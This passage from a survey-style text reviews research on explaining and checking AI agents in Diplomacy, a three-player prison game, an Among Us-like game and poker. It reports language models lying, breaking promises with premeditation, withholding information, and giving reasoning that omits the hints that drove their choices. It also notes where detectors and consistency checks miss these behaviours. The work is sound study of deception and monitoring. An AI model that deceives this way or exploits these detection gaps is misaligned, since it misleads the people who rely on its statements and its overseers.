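We can try this on the earlier example, in which Austria moves into Bohemia with Italian support and takes Venice from Italy. The table below uses invented numbers for each power's expected share of the final reward. For simplicity, we leave out the other four powers and apply no discount. Austria's orders are fixed in the first four simulations, and Austria chooses freely in the other five.

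| Simulation | Austria's orders | Austria | Italy | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bohemia and Venice | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2 | Bohemia and Venice | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Bohemia and Venice | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 4 | Bohemia and Venice | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 5 | Free | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 6 | Free | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 7 | Free | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 8 | Free | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
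| 9 | Free | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Austria's average over the first four simulations is (0.26 + 0.24 + 0.18 + 0.24) / 4 = 0.23. Italy's is 0.09 and Russia's is 0.13, so the utility vector is (0.23, 0.09, 0.13). Suppose that leaving the fleet in Trieste gives (0.19, 0.16, 0.10). Taking Venice then raises Austria's utility by 0.04 and Russia's by 0.03, and lowers Italy's by 0.07.

The correlation is calculated from the five free simulations, in which Austria averages 0.18 and Italy 0.14. Austria's results differ from its average by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 hundredths, and Italy's by −2, −4, 4, 0 and 2. Multiplying these differences in pairs and adding the products gives 8 + 8 + 0 + 0 + 8 = 24. The squares add up to 40 for each country, so the correlation is 24 / √(40 × 40) = 0.6. The same calculation for Austria and Russia gives −0.7. By this measure, taking Venice hurts a friend, Italy, and helps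 an enemy, Russia.

We can't conclude from the correlation that Austria and Italy help each other. In simulation 9 both do well and Russia does badly, perhaps because Russia made a mistake. Orner and colleagues say the number measures friendliness only if we can assume that one player's actions affect the other's payoff.

A correlation of zero isn't quite neutral in Diplomacy either. Because the seven rewards add up to 1, any gain for one power is a loss for the other six combined. If all seven powers' results varied equally, the average correlation between two of them would be −1/6. Two powers with a correlation of zero would then have more closely aligned results than the average pair.

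Five simulations are far too few for a real estimate. To find out how many are enough, Orner and colleagues repeated their Diplomacy estimates 50 times at each of several sample sizes and compared the utilities with a reference estimate from 2,500 simulations. They found that a reasonable number of simulations was enough in the positions they examined.

### Explaining a message

To test the method on messages, Orner and colleagues designed a three-player game called Communicate Out of Prison. The players are suspects in a robbery. In each of four rounds, every player writes privately to one other player. They then announce simultaneously whether each of the others is innocent or guilty. All three get 5 years in prison if everyone calls everyone innocent, and 20 years if everyone calls everyone guilty. But if two players call each other innocent and the third guilty, those two go free and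 the third gets 20 years.

GPT-4 played all three suspects and was told to give each a different personality. The con-artist was cruel and manipulative, the "simple-person" was honest and trusting, and the politician was selfish but fairly honest and disliked manipulators. If we ignore the conversation, accusing both of the others never gets a player a longer sentence than another announcement would. The con-artist accused both in 31 of 40 games, yet it received 660 years in prison in total, while the politician received 140 and the simple-person 120. The other two usually accused the con-artist, presumably largely because of what the players said to one another.

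In this game, the position is the conversation so far and the action is the next message. There is no trained value function, so the program adds the message to the conversation, has GPT-4 play the game to the end several times, and averages the sentences. Orner and colleagues wrote two messages from the politician to the simple-person, one friendly and one extremely hostile, and got these results:

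| Message | Con-artist | Simple-person | Politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | −17 | −2 | −5 |
| Hostile | 0 | −18 | −14 |

The numbers are years in prison, written as negative payoffs. The friendly message takes 9 years off the politician's sentence and 16 off the simple-person's, and adds 17 to the con-artist's. This gives the politician a good reason to send it. But the numbers depend only on how the game turns out, so a lie with the same effect on the announcements would get the same explanation as a truthful message.

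The correlations also matched what Orner and colleagues expected. They had written the personalities so that the politician and the simple-person would ally against the con-artist, and the correlations showed this alliance. When they replaced the con-artist with a second politician, the correlations showed a more balanced mix of cooperation and competition.

The probable-actions explanation worked less well. Language models rarely write the same message twice, so there is no most common message to report. Orner and colleagues instead had the model always pick the most likely next piece of text, by setting its temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to zero. In one case, the game then ended with the con-artist free and the other two in prison for 20 years each. This never happened when they replayed the game at a more normal temperature of 0.7. The "probable" outcome was misleading,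 because picking the most likely text at each step does not necessarily produce a likely conversation. Orner and colleagues left this kind of explanation out of their later study of the prison game.

### Agreement about friends and enemies

Orner and colleagues also checked whether the correlations matched people's opinions. A strong Diplomacy player and an intermediate one looked at 30 positions and named up to two of the friendliest powers and two of the most hostile in each. The researchers then ranked the powers by correlation and measured how close to the top the players' choices came, with 1 as a perfect score. Random rankings score fairly well because there are only six other powers.

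| Choices to match | Random ranking | Ranking by supply centres | Ranking by correlation | Other player's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player's enemies | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Strong player's friends | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.725 |
| Intermediate player's enemies | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Intermediate player's friends | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

(The last column gives the middle of a narrow range, since the players did not always rank every power.)

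The correlations did better than chance in every row, but only slightly better for the strong player's friends. For the intermediate player's enemies, counting supply centres worked almost as well. In Risk, the correlations scored 0.81 for enemies and 0.72 for friends, compared with 0.61 for random rankings, but the test used only 12 positions, which the researchers judged themselves.

A mismatch would be hard to interpret, because the correlations reflect how the simulated agents play, while the two players were asked to judge how people would. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), which used the same kind of network, warns that strong Diplomacy agents may play differently from people, so a correlation could describe the agents correctly and still disagree with an expert.

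### What people did with the explanations

For their Diplomacy study, Orner and colleagues recruited 26 people who knew the rules and excluded three who failed a basic test or gave inconsistent answers. Each participant saw three positions, with two possible sets of orders for each. They rated how willing they were to choose each set, then saw an explanation and rated both sets again. The explanation showed the other players' probable actions in one position, the utilities and correlations in another, and all of these in the third.

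After seeing the full explanation, 65% of participants became more willing to choose the orders with the higher expected utility, and none became less willing. After seeing only the probable actions, 57% became more willing and 17% became less willing. Participants also rated how well they understood the orders' effects on allies and enemies. This rating rose for 41% of them with the full explanation, 36% with utilities and correlations, and 23% with only the probable actions, though the last change was not statistically significant.

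The prison-game study began with 38 graduate students in computer science. Each read between one and three conversations and compared two possible messages before and after seeing the utilities and correlations. In 73% of cases, they moved towards the message with the higher expected utility, and in 5% they moved away from it. Their view of which player was friendlier shifted in the expected direction in 59% of cases, and they rated their understanding of the messages' influence higher in 30%. These figures cover 33 of the students, because Orner and colleagues excluded five who said they didn't understand the explanations. Including those five would probably have made the method look less helpful.

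The results show that people followed the explanations, but not that they understood the agent. Participants saw the average years in prison that would follow from a message, then chose which message was better. They also saw a line headed "Friendliness analysis", then answered which player was more friendly and trustworthy. They could have answered both questions by reading off the numbers. Some might have followed false numbers just as readily, but no group in the study was shown any.

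GPT-4 followed the numbers too. When Orner and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of messages, it picked the one with the higher expected utility in 141 of 300 trials without an explanation and 275 of 300 with one. This suggests that the numbers are useful as advice, but we can infer little from it about how GPT-4 chooses without them.

Boggess and colleagues used questions with right answers, such as whether the robots must always finish one task before another. In a study of 20 people, participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with an older kind. Yet they did not rate their understanding significantly higher, and of the seven qualities they rated, only completeness improved significantly. In a second study, with 21 people, the new explanations improved both the answers and the ratings. People's own ratings are therefore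 an unreliable substitute for a test. A similar test in Diplomacy could show people an agent's explained moves and then ask them to predict its orders in a new position. (Whether they would still remember anything a week later is a further question.)

### Whether the consequence was the cause

An explanation of this kind can be right about the consequences of a choice and wrong about why the agent made it. For example, when GPT-4 chose between messages without an explanation, it chose whichever came first in 291 of the 300 trials. If it chose the message that saved it several years in prison, the shorter prison term would be a good justification, but the order of the messages would probably be the cause. Consequences may have mattered more when the difference was obvious, since GPT-4 always preferred a friendly message to an extremely hostile one. It may also choose differently when it writes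 its own messages.

The problem can also arise with agents that have learned to estimate values. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) give the example of an agent that can reach a reward of 2 by either of two routes. The agent values its starting position at 2 whichever route it expects to take, so that value doesn't show which route it expects. They prove that, for this reason, no method can reliably recover an agent's expectations from its learned values alone.

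Their solution is to keep a second record during training. Each time the agent updates its estimate of an action's value, it also updates a map of the states it expects to visit afterwards. In simple cases, multiplying this map by the rewards for those states gives exactly the agent's estimated value. For agents that use deep neural networks, the match is only approximate.

Yau and colleagues tried this on a blackjack agent deliberately trained on too little data. The agent often declined to take another card, and its map showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust. A simulation of its future hands did not show this error, because the simulation used the real odds. In the same way, Austria might take Venice because its opponents in training often attacked from there, even if Italy never does so in the simulations used to explain the move.

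The utility vector also doesn't distinguish the outcomes an agent intended from side effects. In the worked example, it shows that taking Venice lowers Italy's utility by 0.07, whether or not Austria intended that loss. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Italy were certain to suffer the same loss even if the Austrian fleet stayed in Trieste. If Austria would then be just as happy to stay, it intended to weaken Italy. If it would still prefer to take Venice, perhaps to gain the supply centre, Italy's loss was a side effect.

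Part of this criticism can be answered, because some agents choose their moves by simulating the consequences, using the same kind of value function as the explanation. Anthony and colleagues developed Sampled Best Response, which draws several possible sets of orders from a policy and tries each against the same sample of opponents' orders. It then chooses the set with the highest average value for the player. Kramár and colleagues used this procedure to choose moves during play, and Orner and colleagues based their utility estimates on a closely related calculation. An explanation that gives such an agent's scores is faithful, but it doesn't explain why the value function rates a move so highly.

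The Diplomacy network that Orner and colleagues used is a less direct case, because it learned to imitate moves that Sampled Best Response chose during training but does not run that procedure when it picks a move. The training procedure also estimated values from only two samples of opponents' orders, drawn from earlier versions of the network. An average over many new simulations is probably a better forecast, but for that reason it may differ from the estimates that shaped the agent's behaviour.

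Even when an agent runs Sampled Best Response, it considers only its own value, so Italy's expected loss would appear in the explanation of Austria's move without having influenced the choice. Some of the negotiating agents that Kramár and colleagues built do consider the other side. Before proposing a deal, they estimate how much each side would gain compared with having no agreement, and look for a balance between the two. If Austria proposed a deal this way, Italy's expected gain would be part of the reason, and a faithful explanation would have to include it.

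## Whether an agent's claims and promises match what it did

We can often check whether an agent's message was true using only a record of the game, whereas finding out why the agent sent it requires some access to the process that produced it. In Diplomacy, if Austria writes that a Russian army is in Bohemia, Italy can look at the map, and if Austria promises to leave Venice alone, everyone will see its orders a few minutes later. Such checks work on any agent, even one whose developer reveals nothing about its design, but passing them doesn't show that the reasons an agent gives are its actual reasons.

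In hidden-role games, players also make claims about where they were and whom they saw. The other players usually can't check these, but the software that runs the game can.

### Claims about the past

Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *QUACK*, built a game for this purpose. Six agents walk around a ship with ten rooms. Five are Geese, who each have five tasks to do in particular rooms. The sixth is a Duck, an impostor who can kill a Goose in the same room and must then wait five time steps before killing again. Agents see only the room they are in. When one of them reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, they all stop to talk and then vote on whom to eject. The Geese win if they eject the Duck, finish their tasks or survive until time runs out. The Duck wins once only one Goose is left.

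The check on what the agents say in meetings has four steps:

1. The game engine logs the full state of the game on every tick, including each agent's room, movements and task progress.
2. GPT-5.5 reads each statement from a meeting and lists the claims in it in a fixed format. A claim can be about somebody's location or route, a sighting, an activity, a suspicion, or another player's innocence. It also carries a time, such as "at the start" or "when I found the body."
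3. A program with no language model in it turns that time into a range of ticks and looks up what happened. For a sighting, it checks whether the two players could see each other. For a task, it looks for work on that task in the room the speaker named.
4. The program marks the claim as true, false, in the wrong room, a near miss or unverifiable. A near miss is a claim such as "I was there the whole time" when the speaker was there only briefly. Unverifiable claims don't count towards the results.

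Accusations need a different test, because a Goose can suspect the wrong player for good reasons. The program counts an accusation as "strictly unsupported" if the accuser had no first-hand basis for it and nobody else had already named the same suspect in that meeting. This standard is lenient, because calling the meeting counts as a first-hand basis, and an accusation also passes if it repeats a name that another player brought up for no reason.

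Yuan and colleagues ran 270 games with three models, which played both with copies of themselves and against one another.

| Model | Wins as Geese | Geese's spatial claims that were false | Geese's accusations that were strictly unsupported | Wins as Duck | Duck's claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.4% | 11.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.1% | 17.3% | 12.2% | 32.2% | 24.5% |
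| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 16.4% | 12.1% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| All | 75.6% | 15.1% | 11.5% | 24.4% | 22.1% |

(Spatial claims are those about locations and sightings.)

GPT-5.5's crews won the most games, but about one in six of their spatial claims was false. Claude's crews made the fewest false spatial claims but were the least likely to eject the Duck after a meeting in which it said something verifiably false. They did so 58.4% of the time, compared with 86.8% for GPT-5.5's crews. Win rates alone would not have revealed either problem. Misread images don't seem to be the main cause of the false spatial claims, because GPT-5.5 still made them when it played from text descriptions alone.

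### False claims and lies

Yuan and colleagues call a Goose's false spatial claims hallucination and a Duck's false claims deception, but the log doesn't support this distinction. In one game, a Goose claimed to have seen Diana alive in Security when Diana was already dead. In another, a Duck claimed to have passed through Security and seen Eve alive there when Eve was already dead. Both claims contradict the log in the same way, and they differ only in the speaker's role. Geese have little reason to lie, but only 76.8% of their verifiable claims were true. For Ducks, the figure was 62.6%. Some of the Ducks' false claims are therefore probably mistakes like those the Geese make.

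The Ducks' lies also look crude, but the program has no way to classify most subtle lies as subtle. It counted only 1.3% of their deceptive claims as near misses, a category limited to claims about how long something lasted. The rest flatly contradicted the log. The Duck's instructions recommend a cover story that mixes "real information with strategically omitted details." A Duck who did this well would have passed the check, since everything it said would be true.

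*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) found a different pattern in 1,100 games of Among Us, which has similar rules. It sorted statements by type of deception instead of checking them against a log. The agents, all run on the much weaker Llama 3.2, rarely told outright falsehoods. They mostly equivocated, giving vague or hedged answers that they could later deny, and a check for false statements would miss most of this. The agents equivocated more under suspicion, but this rarely helped them win.

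There is also some doubt about the size of QUACK's percentages. A person checked 200 of the extracted claims and found that the pipeline had read and judged 199 of them correctly. In 20 statements containing 223 claims, it had found 220. This sounds nearly perfect. However, when Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 extract the claims from 30 of the same games instead of GPT-5.5, the results changed a good deal:

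| Measure | GPT-5.5 extracts | Claude Opus 4.7 extracts |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per game | 60.4 | 71.6 |
| Geese's spatial claims that were false | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Duck's claims that were false | 20.5% | 30.0% |
| Accusations that were strictly unsupported | 10.9% | 9.5% |

The games and the rules for judging claims were identical, so the whole difference comes from how the two models read the statements. Claude may have picked up vaguer claims that GPT-5.5 left out, or it may have read more into some sentences than the speaker meant. The share of false spatial claims could plausibly be one in eight or one in five, while the figures for accusations differ less between the two models.

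### Promises in Diplomacy

We can check an agent's promise only after we see its later orders. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, therefore separates false claims about the world from false commitments about the future, and lists Cicero's betrayals under the second category.

Duffy and colleagues checked whether language models playing France in their Diplomacy software kept their promises. They used two copies of GPT-4o as judges. The first read France's messages, picked out promises and sorted them into four types. If it found several possible promises, it kept the one it was most confident about. The second compared that promise with France's next set of orders. It counted the promise as broken if France attacked the other player, helped someone else attack, or failed to do what it had promised.

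On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between. The rates varied much more by type of promise:

| Model | Not to interfere | To defend or not attack | To attack together | To give support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
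| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

These figures come from only eight games per model, and the judging was not very reliable. When Duffy and colleagues had three judges mark the same 50 messages, the judges agreed 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.5. It is calculated as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement we would expect by chance. A kappa of 0.5 with 84% agreement implies that chance alone would have produced about 68%. All three judges were also GPT-4o, with different settings for randomness. Their agreement shows how consistent GPT-4o is with itself, and they could all have made the same mistakes.

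Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood which promises would restrict their strategy, and broke those while keeping the others. But some promises were also harder to carry out, which could explain part of the pattern. A player can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support, it has to write a precise order. The software's list of possible orders left out support for other powers' units, so the models had to work those orders out themselves. They therefore probably broke some promises by mistake. Difficulty explains less about promises of joint attacks, which the models broke nearly as often, because a joint attack often needs only an ordinary move.

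The tracker can also miss a betrayal because it checks only the next turn's orders. In autumn 1906 of one game, Kimi-K2, as France, demanded that Italy pull back two armies and offered in return to send a French army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone. Italy did everything France asked, and France seems to have kept its word in the next turn's orders. In spring 1908, France invaded Italy, using the army in Tuscany to attack Rome.

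### Offers that are too good to be true

*Should I Trust You?* presents CTRL-D, a method meant to help the recipient of a proposal detect a betrayal before the orders are revealed. It estimates what each side would gain if the sender were lying.

CTRL-D first parses the message into the orders it proposes for the recipient, *i*, and the orders it promises from the sender, *j*. Call these âᵢ and âⱼ. It also needs the orders each would otherwise play, aᵢ and aⱼ. Cicero's value function then estimates the future reward u of each player for different combinations of orders, which gives three numbers:

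Bait = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ)

Switch = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ)

Edge = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

Bait is what the recipient gains by accepting an honest offer. Switch is what the recipient loses if it accepts and the sender plays something else. Edge is what the sender gains from the recipient's acceptance if the sender breaks the deal.

We can apply this to Austria's request for support into Bohemia, again with invented numbers. Suppose Italy's value is 0.16 if it gives the support and Austria leaves Venice alone, and 0.15 if Italy brings its army home instead. The bait is 0.01. If Italy gives the support and Austria takes Venice, Italy's value falls to 0.09. The switch is therefore 0.07, and Italy would be risking much more than it could gain. If Austria goes for Venice, its value is 0.23 when Italy's army is busy in Tyrolia and 0.18 when that army has gone home, so the edge is 0.05.

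A small neural network uses the three numbers and a representation of the message's wording to decide whether to flag the message. The researchers trained and tested it on games in which the human players had marked which of their own messages contained lies. Of the 1,000 test messages, 80 were lies. CTRL-D flagged 20, and 19 of those were lies. Llama 3.1, a general language model, flagged 45.5% of all messages when prompted to judge them directly, and more than 90% of its flags were wrong.

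However, CTRL-D missed the other 61 lies, even though the researchers tried to catch as many as they could. In 41 of these, the parser found no proposed move, so the formulas had no input. Feigned loyalty and false excuses are hard to catch this way.

In the one false alarm, Germany encouraged Russia to move into Galicia and promised not to interfere. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its word. Bait, switch and edge measure how tempting a betrayal would be, and an honest player can be in a tempting position. In our example, the three numbers would be the same even if Austria had never considered taking Venice.

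The researchers also ran CTRL-D on games from Meta's collection, where it flagged 1.4% of messages and was right about 73% of the time. The players in these games had not marked their lies, so reviewers compared each promise with the sender's final orders. This is a weaker test, because it would count a sincere promise as a lie if the player later changed their mind.

### Error, lie, change of mind and failed execution

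Suppose Italy promises to support Austria's move into Bohemia, but the support never comes. There are at least four possible explanations, and different records reveal them.

| Explanation | Example | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Italy thought it had an army in Tyrolia, but the army was in Piedmont | The board when Italy made the promise |
| Failed execution | Italy tried to order the support but named the wrong province | The orders as Italy first wrote them |
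| Change of mind | Italy meant to help, then Russia warned it that Austria was about to take Venice | Italy's plans before the promise and after the warning |
| Lie | Italy had already decided to bring its army home | Italy's plan before the promise |

An ordinary game log is enough to identify many errors, but it may not show when an agent tried to act and failed. In Duffy and colleagues' software, if a model keeps giving invalid orders for a unit, the program eventually orders the unit to hold. The final orders then show an Italian army holding in Tyrolia, just as they would if Italy had chosen to hold. A developer also needs the rejected order to distinguish the two cases.

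To judge whether a false claim is a lie, we sometimes also need to know what the agent had been told. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had language models compete for resources on a shared planet and told them, falsely, that green energy would restore the environment. In the game, it could only slow the damage. If a model had repeated the false rule to a neighbour, its claim would have been wrong according to the game's code, but not a lie.

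A lie and a change of mind can produce the same messages and orders, so a developer needs a record of the agent's plan, such as Cicero's intents, to tell them apart. General language models have no separate planner, but developers can ask them to write their plans down.

### What a private plan can settle

Duffy and colleagues ask for such a plan by instructing each model to record in its diary which moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them." If Italy wrote that it would not give the support, and then promised it again, we would have good evidence of a lie. They also warn the model that it won't see the full negotiations when it writes its orders, so a model that leaves a promise out of its diary could break that promise because it forgot.

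The timing of an entry matters too. When Kimi-K2 attacked Italy from Tuscany, it wrote in its diary that the move would disrupt Italy's southern holdings, which shows that the attack was deliberate. To show that the offer in 1906 was a lie, we would need an entry from 1906 in which Kimi-K2 was already planning the attack.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, compared what agents announced with what they did. Groups of five language models played six simple games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. An agent broke its commitment if it did something other than what it had announced. The researchers called this premeditated if the private plan had already differed from the announcement, and impulsive if the agent had announced its real plan and then departed from it.

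In the Diner's Dilemma, one of the games, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. GPT-5.2 broke its commitments 96.7% of the time, nearly always with premeditation. It typically said it would order the cheap meal while planning to order the expensive one. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice, only 4.5% of its broken commitments were premeditated, so by this measure it mostly changed its mind after making them.

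A premeditated false announcement can be harmless. Groups of Llama 4 Maverick agents announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, the reverse of what GPT-5.2 did. They broke their commitments 98.4% of the time, yet each earned 2.99 points per round, compared with 2.00 for the GPT-5.2 agents. An agent can also become truthful without becoming more cooperative. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 played together, they ordered the expensive meal from the start. At first they falsely announced the cheap meal about 90% of the time, but by the fourth round they were all truthfully announcing the expensive one.

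Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a plan is more text from the model and may not reflect the computation behind the action. This is a separate question from whether the plan and the announcement agree. The study's procedure may also have encouraged the result. The planning prompt asked the model what it would do and, as a separate item, what it would say in public, which suggests that the two might differ. The software then showed the model its plan again before the announcement and before the final choice. A model that tends to stay consistent with earlier text would probably carry out whatever it had written.

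Instructions matter in the other experiments too. QUACK's prompt tells Ducks to claim that they were doing tasks, so a Duck that invents a task is following advice. Bhandary and colleagues found that their agents made false declarations about whom they would attack even without permission to lie. Permission mainly increased bluffing and diversion, and had less effect on direct backstabbing. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a way to look for the source of a deceptive strategy. In one condition, the prompt tells a model only that it is an automated trading system. In another, the prompt adds the goal of protecting a profit and says that an honest report would lose that profit. If the model deceives only in the second condition, the added text is the likely trigger. Deception in the first wouldn't prove that the model devised the strategy itself, because it could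 have learned the strategy from its training text.

### Planned silence

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the experiments themselves had produced the high rates of premeditation. They put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where the agents gathered resources and could message one another freely or not at all. The prompts presented the agents' goals as a story and never mentioned deception or strategy.

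When all the agents had compatible goals, there were about four impulsive rounds of deception for every premeditated one, and when they were competing, the ratio was reversed. Premeditation therefore doesn't require a prompt that asks separately about words and actions. But the rate of over 90% in some of the earlier games was probably due in part to the set-up, which made every agent announce something in every round. We can't say how much the set-up contributed, because the model and the game changed along with the prompts.

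The agents with compatible goals deceived in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for the competing agents. Some of these deceptive messages may have been mistakes, since agents who want the same thing have less reason to mislead one another. The competing agents also wrote less and hoarded more.

The agents often planned to withhold something, and for that reason between 61% and 93% of the premeditated rounds, depending on the group, contained no deceptive message. The methods described so far would miss those rounds, because QUACK needs a false claim, Duffy and colleagues' tracker needs a broken promise, and CTRL-D needs an offer. To detect a planned omission, a developer would have to compare what the agent knew and planned with what it told the others, then decide which of the missing facts it should have mentioned. In Diplomacy, that decision is a matter of judgement, because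 no player tells a neighbour everything. For example, a developer would have to decide whether Austria, which never told Italy about the fleet in Trieste, should have done so.

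## Whether the stated reasoning produces the move

Kimi-K2 wrote in its diary that attacking Italy would disrupt Italy's southern holdings. That may have been its real reason, or it may have chosen the attack first and then written a reason to fit. We can't tell which by comparing diaries with messages and orders, because the comparison doesn't show whether the text influenced the choice.

For testing, we can call stated reasoning faithful to the extent that the decision depends on it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) divides this into whether the agent's conclusion follows from its reasoning and whether its action matches its conclusion. A Diplomacy agent could fail at either step. It could write that Venice is empty and that it should take any empty centre, then conclude that its fleet should stay in Trieste. Or it could conclude that it should take Venice, then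 order the fleet to hold.

### A hand of poker

Wang tested both steps in Texas Hold'em, where a program can work out a reasonable action for every decision. Each player has two private cards and shares up to five cards on the table. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise it. If nobody has bet, a player can also check (stay in without betting).

A player's equity is the chance of winning the pot if the hand goes to the end. The pot odds are the price of calling, as a share of the pot after the call:

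pot odds = call / (pot + call)

For example, if the pot holds 50 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167, so a player who wins one time in six would break even by calling. A player with an equity of 0.42 would get back an average of 0.42 × 60 = 25.2 chips for the 10 chips paid (ignoring any later bets).

In the main test, the prompt told each agent to write its equity, the pot odds, a rule and its decision on labelled lines before acting. The prompt supplied the rule, which was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one logged hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and restated the rule correctly. Under the rule, it should have raised, because its equity was above 0.217. It decided to call, explaining that its hand had only "marginal strength" against several opponents.

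This may not have been bad poker. Pot odds show whether calling is better than folding, but they are little help in deciding whether raising is better still. Wang's check only tests whether the decision follows from what the agent wrote, though, so it doesn't depend on the rule being good. A more serious complication is that the agent gave a reason of its own that the rule leaves out. The rule came from the prompt, and restating it doesn't show that the model had adopted it.

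### Which step fails

The agents nearly always did what they had said they would do. When the decision had its own labelled line, the action contradicted it 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. (DeepSeek's figure covers the 62% of its responses that included the line.)

Wang also tried a simple program that searched the agents' free text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one as the conclusion. By that measure, Haiku contradicted itself 26.4% of the time and Flash-Lite 22.0%. Most of these contradictions were the program's mistakes, because a model may mention raising after it has decided to call. The program couldn't be used on DeepSeek, which keeps its reasoning in a separate field. The gap between the two measurements suggests that extracting conclusions from prose can give misleading estimates of faithfulness.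 But the labelled line is an easy test, since the model only has to repeat a decision it has just written.

The step from reasoning to conclusion was less reliable. To check each decision, Wang used a program to estimate the equity by playing out the hand 500 times with random cards, then compared the decision with the one the rule gives for that estimate. Haiku's decision differed in 38% of cases. The table shows the sources of the 653 Haiku errors and 466 DeepSeek errors in which all the labelled lines were readable.

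| Source of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Stated equity was wrong by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision contradicted the restated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

The logged hand belongs in the second row. Haiku misapplied the rule in this way 218 times, and 99.5% of these errors were cautious, meaning that the model called, checked or folded when the rule required a raise. Wang argues that a model that couldn't compare two numbers would make mistakes in both directions.

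The rule itself probably accounts for some of the imbalance. When nobody has bet, staying in costs nothing, so the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05. A model that sensibly checks its weak hands will often break this rule, always in the cautious direction.

Still, another experiment supports the idea that Haiku was hedging. Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the quality of its hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, so Haiku could follow the rule in many of the cases where it otherwise would not have. Nearly all the remaining misapplications were still cautious. Putting the rule in the prompt without asking for written working did not reliably help any of the three models.

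### Valid arguments that do no work

If Haiku had written the same numbers and decided to raise, it would have passed both checks. But it might have chosen to raise because it held an ace and a king, and then written down an equity figure that fitted the decision. GPT-4 nearly always picked whichever message came first in the prison game, but it could probably also have passed both checks by giving a sound argument about prison terms.

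Consistency checks can therefore catch some unfaithful reasoning, but they can't show that an argument influenced the decision. To test that, researchers have to intervene, either by adding an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it, or by changing the reasoning and checking whether the decision changes. Both methods of testing language models go back to papers from 2023.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

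Turpin and colleagues introduced the first method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They built a bias into the prompt, for instance by making option A the right answer in every solved example. The models shifted towards the biased answer and wrote arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe the usual test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* A researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. When Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models, the reasoning didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of the switches. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), larger models that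 learned to reason through reinforcement learning acknowledged in less than 20% of cases that they had relied on a hint. According to the review of earlier work in *Lie to Me* (2026), these models are still substantially more faithful than models without this training.

Zaman and Srivastava think researchers have read too much into these results. Any explanation in words has to leave things out, so reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. They took the cases that had failed the hint test and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of these cases, and in one setting it changed in 60%. The reasoning had helped to produce those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

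They also generated many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one response in *k* would mention the hint. If *c* of *n* responses mention it, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. For one model and the professor hint, this chance came close to 0.9 with 16 responses. That sounds reassuring, but a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses would reach 0.89, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. Someone who reads a single diary entry would still miss the influence most of the time. When the hint was a mark beside the answer or a line of metadata, extra responses hardly helped at all.

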